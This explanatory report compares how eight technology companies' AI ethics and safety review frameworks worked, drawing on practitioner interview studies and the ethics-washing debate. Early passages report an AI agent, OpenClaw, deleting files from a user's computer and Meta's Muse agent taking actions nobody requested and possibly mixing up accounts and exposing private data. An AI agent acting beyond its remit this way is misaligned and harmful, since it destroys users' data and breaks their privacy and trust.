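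Meta had published some safety work before the launch. Under its framework for advanced models, Meta promises to report how it tested each model, what it found and why it decided to release the model. It describes these reports as a way to show that it meets its own standards. In a 3 June report on the AI model Muse Spark Contemplating, Meta (2026) concluded that existing safeguards were adequate, partly because the model still refused dangerous requests in chemistry and biology. Summer Yue, one of the report's two contacts, had experienced a different danger when an agent called OpenClaw deleted files from her computer.

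Refusing to help with a chemical weapon is important, but it is little evidence that an agent will keep two people's messages apart. The review required by the FTC's order is the most relevant to that question. Muse should have needed a Privacy Review Statement because it was a completely new product that handles private information. The order does not require Meta to publish the statement, so outsiders can't check how thorough it was.

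Problems appeared within about ten weeks. Muse was taking actions nobody had requested, and Meta employees feared it was mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data, according to internal posts described in Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026). *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees* (Ma, 2026) reports that one employee got a reminder on her personal phone to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service.

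The posts do not show the cause. The employee may have given Muse access to her messages without realising how it would use them, in which case the permission settings were less clear than Meta had hoped. If Muse did mix up accounts, the fault was more serious, and a privacy review should look for that kind of fault before launch.

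## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The eight cases differ most in who could stop a product and how long the rules lasted.

| Case | Did review come early enough? | Who settled disputes? | Could anyone stop a launch or sale? | What can outsiders check? | Did the rule last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's ethics team | No, the cropping model was already in use | Executives and the models' owners | The team had no stated power to | Papers, code and a public contest | No, a new owner laid off the team |
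| X and Grok | Staff gave early warnings, without effect | Managers at xAI, under Musk | X's safety staff could not | Outside counts of images, regulators' findings | No, xAI loosened its limits in 2025 |
| Amazon and police face recognition | No, the ban followed years of sales | Amazon | Yes, Amazon can cut off a customer | The terms, but not who uses the software | Yes, since 2020 |
| Amazon's own models | Yes, testing starts during training | Senior leaders | Yes on paper, with no known refusal | Test reports, with none yet for Ergo | Yes, but it suits downloadable models badly |
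| Google's Ethical AI team | It did research, not product review | Research managers | This team could not, but another could | The paper and leaked emails | No, both leaders soon left |
| Google's weapons pledge | Yes for the drone bid, unclear for the Pentagon deal | Executives | Yes, Google left the drone contest | The principles, but not the Pentagon contract | No, Google removed it in 2025 |
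| Microsoft's Standard | Yes in the published examples | Unclear below the top council | Yes, Microsoft refused a police sale | Yearly reports without a count of refusals | Mostly, though one ethics team closed |
| Meta's reviews | Before launch, but the chatbot rules still passed | Zuckerberg, in privacy disputes | Yes on paper | Redacted assessments and leaks | Only the review that the law requires |

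In every case, people inside the company made the final decision before a launch or sale, usually executives who also answered for its commercial results. Regulators, courts and journalists became involved afterwards. Even the Federal Trade Commission's order on Meta, the strictest legal arrangement among the eight, requires the company to record a risk but leaves it free to launch. A framework can still make a warning harder for an executive to ignore.

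Several companies also separated the people who recognised a harm from the people who could act on it. X's safety staff saw the danger in Grok's image tools but had almost no say over the model. At Meta, the legal, public policy and engineering staff and the chief ethicist could have objected to the chatbot rules, but they approved them. Google gave one team the freedom to criticise AI and another some power to block products. Microsoft came closest to combining the two in its Sensitive Uses reviews, which may be why most known examples of early redesign come from Microsoft. But Microsoft also publishes more about its reviews than the others do, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

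### What the changes cost

Companies made many of their clearest changes where they had little money to lose. Twitter removed a cropping model that users disliked, Microsoft withdrew a minor feature for reading emotions, and Meta deleted chatbot rules that it could hardly defend in public. Companies responded more weakly to faults closer to their main business. Twitter left its feed ranking alone, Google suppressed criticism of the kind of model it was investing in, and Microsoft launched an image generator without the protections for artists that its ethics team had proposed.

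Cost is only part of the explanation, because the cheap changes were often also the simple ones. Twitter could remove its cropping model, but correcting the feed would have been hard even if revenue had not mattered.

X is a cleaner test. The restrictions it introduced in January 2026 were incomplete but sharply reduced the number of sexualised images. They needed no new scientific discovery, so X and xAI could have introduced them before the launch. The main change between the launch and the restrictions was the pressure on the companies, so the earlier obstacle was probably unwillingness.

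Two decisions don't fit the pattern well. In 2018 Google gave up Project Maven and dropped its bid for a $10 billion contract, and in 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit during a war. Both carried a real commercial risk. But Google was mostly giving up future growth, since its main income came from search, and Microsoft kept other business with Israel. Amazon's moratorium on police use of its face recognition is harder to classify because the company has not said how much it earned from that use.

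### Rules that someone else can enforce

The voluntary arrangements were easy to end. Twitter's new owner dissolved the ethics team within days of taking over, Meta broke up two specialist teams, and Google deleted its list of banned applications, which had included weapons, in February 2025. Trust and safety rules were just as easy to change. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes how Meta ended third-party fact-checking and greatly reduced its automatic detection of harmful posts in January 2025, shortly before President Trump's second inauguration.

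Meta's privacy review has survived every reorganisation since 2020 because a federal order requires it. Legal requirements have done more to keep such procedures in place than to maintain their quality. Meta could still hand most of the review work to software, and X could file yearly risk reports that left out Grok. California's SB 53 requires a company to follow its own safety framework but lets the company rewrite it.

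A ban written into a contract is less like a law than it looks. Amazon's ban on police face matching is part of its terms of service, which are an agreement between Amazon and its customers. If a police department broke the ban and arrested the wrong man, he might sue the police, but he probably couldn't make Amazon enforce the clause, because he isn't a party to the contract. Amazon can also delete the clause. For the public, the ban is therefore a voluntary commitment by Amazon. It has lasted about six and a half years, slightly less than Google's pledge did, so its survival is weak evidence that contract terms last longer than principles.

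Contract terms still help a company that wants to act against a customer. When Microsoft cut off the Israeli unit, it could point to its existing terms of service instead of inventing a rule during a public dispute. But a contract can also restrict the supplier. Google's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly denies Google any veto over lawful government decisions.

The most important difference is whether an outsider can enforce the rule. The FTC can demand Meta's records and take it to court, and Zuckerberg faces personal penalties if he makes a false certification. No outsider had comparable power to enforce Google's principles.

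### Where the decisions began

Decisions prompted from inside a company mostly came before any known harm to people. Microsoft's reviewers advised against the police sale in California, Google withdrew from the drone contest after an ethics review, and Amazon strengthened its filters after its own study of radiological attacks. Decisions prompted from outside usually came later. X restricted Grok after millions of images had appeared, and Meta changed its chatbot rules after Reuters sent questions.

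The press had the most visible effect. A reporter with a leaked document asks about a particular rule or customer, and the company has to answer within days. Investors usually ask for a new policy or a general assessment, which a board can oppose more easily. Shareholder proposals at Amazon and Microsoft failed, although Amazon's reply to one publicly described its safeguards. Staff pressure worked against Maven in 2018 but failed against Google's Pentagon deal in 2026.

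Internal review and outside scrutiny are often hard to separate. Microsoft's reviewers could draw on independent research into errors in face recognition, and Reuters could expose Meta's chatbot rules only because it had obtained an internal document. An employee whose warning has no effect inside the company may be able to change a product by talking to a journalist, but at much greater personal risk.

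### What practitioners say about their work

Most decisions about AI products never become news, so interviews with the people who take part in them can help show whether the eight cases are unusual.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. One of the researchers, Rumman Chowdhury, was then at Accenture and would soon take over Twitter's ethics team. Most of the interviews took place in late 2019, when the field was new. Eleven of the 26 did responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Their organisations usually acted only under pressure from the media or regulators. Some practitioners got colleagues to listen by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out about a problem.

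Rakova and her colleagues also presented their early findings at a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed how an AI company should organise this work. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to be able to veto a system, and wanted no other consideration to override that veto. None of the eight cases includes a veto that strong.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The researchers found that official policies, daily practice and results did not match, which sociologists call "decoupling". Most of the staff lacked the authority to require changes, so they relied on persuasion and personal contacts. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large companies about this work. Of the six who replied, only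 one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

Staff who depend on persuasion take personal risks. A warning may delay a launch that their colleagues' promotions depend on. One man, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to become the whistleblower if something went wrong, and nothing would have protected him. Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google.

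Frequent reorganisations made persuasion harder. An intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier projects had tried. This makes the reshuffles at Google, Microsoft and Meta look more damaging than the companies suggested. Even if everyone keeps a job, a reviewer who moves to another division may lose the engineers who answered her questions and the manager who supported her.

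By 2023, some companies required ethics reviews before release. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 US-based professionals from eight companies to find out whether their work changed products. Staff had become fairly good at measuring problems, but product teams still decided what to do about them. At a company with well-defined release procedures, a scientist working on a major launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

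Three arguments did persuade product teams: that the law required a change, that the change would improve the product, and that the company faced a public crisis. A manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that if fairness work carried no legal risk and clearly hurt the product's results, there was "just virtually no way" to get it done. The study supports the pattern in the eight cases with evidence from ordinary decisions as well as scandals.

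Relying on the law also has a drawback. One participant's team had worked on explaining AI decisions to users, then moved to legal compliance and had less time for wider concerns. Employees who want to protect users may therefore gain influence by citing a statute but lose the freedom to work on anything it doesn't cover.

Trust and safety staff describe similar conflicts, although their field is older. Blackwell ran workshops with 33 content moderation professionals from companies and civil society. They described long-standing underinvestment in protecting users and commercial goals that conflict with users' safety.

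### What 161 studies add

In their August 2026 review, Deng and colleagues draw on much more evidence. They looked for peer-reviewed studies published between 2018 and August 2025 that gathered evidence directly from people in industry. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched academic databases, and then followed citations until they found nothing new. They read all 161 papers without generative AI and grouped the findings into themes.

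In earlier studies, many practitioners had never heard of the software tools that test a model for bias, while in recent ones many used such tools and adapted them to their own products. For some developers, fairness testing had become a habit, and some companies counted good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Awareness had also grown. The best evidence for this comes from the researcher Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. Most other comparisons over time involve different people, so a change in who took part could explain some of the difference.

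Lack of knowledge remains a major obstacle. More than 120 of the papers report that even people assigned to this work often lack the expertise to do it well. Some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked results that made their model look fair. Others tried to remove bias by deleting the column for sex, which often fails because a model can infer sex from other details, such as a first name or job history.

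Organisations still gave the work low priority. Leaders often resisted it when it would cost money or delay a release, and start-ups had even less time and money for it than large companies. The cases at Microsoft and Meta are consistent with this mixture of progress and resistance. Both companies have far more elaborate procedures than in 2018, but a reviewer who wants to delay a profitable product still has to persuade people who want to launch it.

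Responsibility becomes harder to trace when one company builds a model and another puts it in a product, because the first may not see how people use the model and the second may not know how it was trained. X and xAI had a version of this problem despite sharing an owner.

The law seems to influence what practitioners worry about. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys in the review that compared practitioners' priorities, which Deng and colleagues connect to existing privacy laws. But fairness and transparency ranked near the top in only two of the surveys and lower in the others.

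Without more controlled experiments, nobody can say with much confidence which procedures work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show why a reviewer felt ignored, but they are a poor way to measure how much harm the reviewer prevented. An experiment might give half of a company's product teams an early ethics review and the other half only the usual late one, then compare the faults that testers find.

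The number of papers that mention a problem also doesn't measure how many companies have it, since several studies may have interviewed people at the same few firms. Most of the research concerns older predictive systems, such as credit scoring, and little of it covers the companies that build the most advanced models. Participants came mainly from Western countries.

Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that qualified for the review, so they were partly assessing their own research. They may have been inclined to see progress in a field they helped build. But they also report that most of the literature describes companies neglecting this work, which is unflattering to their employer.

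### The argument over ethics washing

Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, sets out the case that corporate ethics is largely ethics washing. In this account, companies adopt principles that are too abstract to settle a real dispute and give nobody the power to enforce them. They treat ethics as a matter of better design, which leaves out the question of whether to build a product at all. They prefer reforms that cost almost nothing, and they use the resulting reputation for ethics to argue that governments don't need to regulate them.

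Green cites an expert group that advised the European Commission on AI, where only four of the 52 members were ethicists. One of them, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was responsible for drafting "red lines" that AI should never cross, but industry representatives had them removed. Green also cites Google's treatment of Gebru and Mitchell as a sign that the company welcomed ethics research only while it did not threaten the main business.

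Much in the eight cases supports this argument. Google published a list of things it would never do, then deleted it when its leaders changed their minds. Microsoft advertises how many reviews it carries out but doesn't say how many products they stopped. However, Google's exit from the drone contest is hard to explain as ethics washing. Google hid the fact that an ethics review had led it to turn down this weapons project. If it ran such reviews only for its image, it would have announced the reason.

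Motives and effects can also differ. An executive may fund an ethics team to please journalists, and the team may still persuade engineers to fix a dangerous product. Ali and colleagues reject a simple ethics washing explanation because the staff they interviewed did achieve changes, though inconsistently. Conversely, Meta's approvers may have sincerely wanted to protect children, but the rules they approved allowed chatbots to flirt with children.

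Bietti (2021), in an essay for *Technology Ethics in Action*, criticises both ethics washing and what she calls "ethics bashing", the habit of dismissing ethics itself because companies misuse the word. Anyone who calls a corporate ethics board a sham is making a moral judgement, so critics need moral reasoning as much as companies do. She also concludes that companies' ethics programmes are mostly wrong by the standards of moral philosophy, because the companies use ethics to protect profits and reputation. She thinks Facebook's Oversight Board, for example, draws attention to decisions about posts and away from the algorithms that choose what people see.

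The best reply to the ethics washing charge is that routine reviews prevent harms nobody hears about. Microsoft's reviewers required a doctor's approval before its radiology tool could add a draft to a patient's record. If that stopped a false diagnosis, neither the patient nor the press would know. Staff often can't tell either. Ahlawat and colleagues found that teams had trouble showing which harms they had averted, which made it harder to keep their funding.

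This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks the frameworks do nothing, but a weaker one to Green, who could accept that reviewers fix many small faults and still say that they rarely block a product the company badly wants. The reply is also unconvincing without evidence, because any company can claim to have prevented disasters that never happened. Still, Microsoft's silence about refusals is only weak evidence that there were few, since Google kept quiet about a refusal of its own.

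### The selection problem

The public record of what these frameworks do is biased toward their failures. A failure can produce victims, leaked documents and lawsuits, while a refusal usually produces only an internal email, and a redesign may leave no trace except a slightly different product.

Suppose one company develops 50 dangerous products and its reviewers stop or fix 45 of them. Another develops six and its reviewers fix one. The remaining five products at each company cause public scandals, so the two companies look equally bad from outside. But the first company's reviewers caught 90% of the dangerous products, and the second's caught about 17%. Outsiders can't calculate these rates from the scandals alone, because they would also need to know how many dangerous products the reviewers stopped or fixed.

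The bias can also make companies look better, because some failures stay hidden too, such as false face matches that the people questioned never learn about. Companies can publicise sales they refused, as Microsoft did with the Californian police agency, and leave out those that executives approved over their reviewers' objections. There could be more hidden failures than hidden successes, or fewer.

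Interviews only partly solve the problem. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or unusually confident that their employers would not punish them.

The eight cases can't show how often a framework works. They are better evidence of who wins when a conflict becomes serious, because leaks and investigations often reveal who gave a warning and who overruled it. But the disputes that became public may be the ones the companies handled worst.

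A random sample of internal reviews would be more informative than another collection of scandals. An outside assessor could pick 200 reviews at random from a company's files and compare what the product team first proposed, what the reviewers asked for, and what the company released. If reviewers had substantially changed 20 of the products, the share across all the company's reviews would probably be between about 6% and 14%. The sample would still miss ideas that engineers dropped before review and products they never submitted. Meta's independent privacy assessor already has some of the access this would require, though the public version of its first report was heavily redacted.
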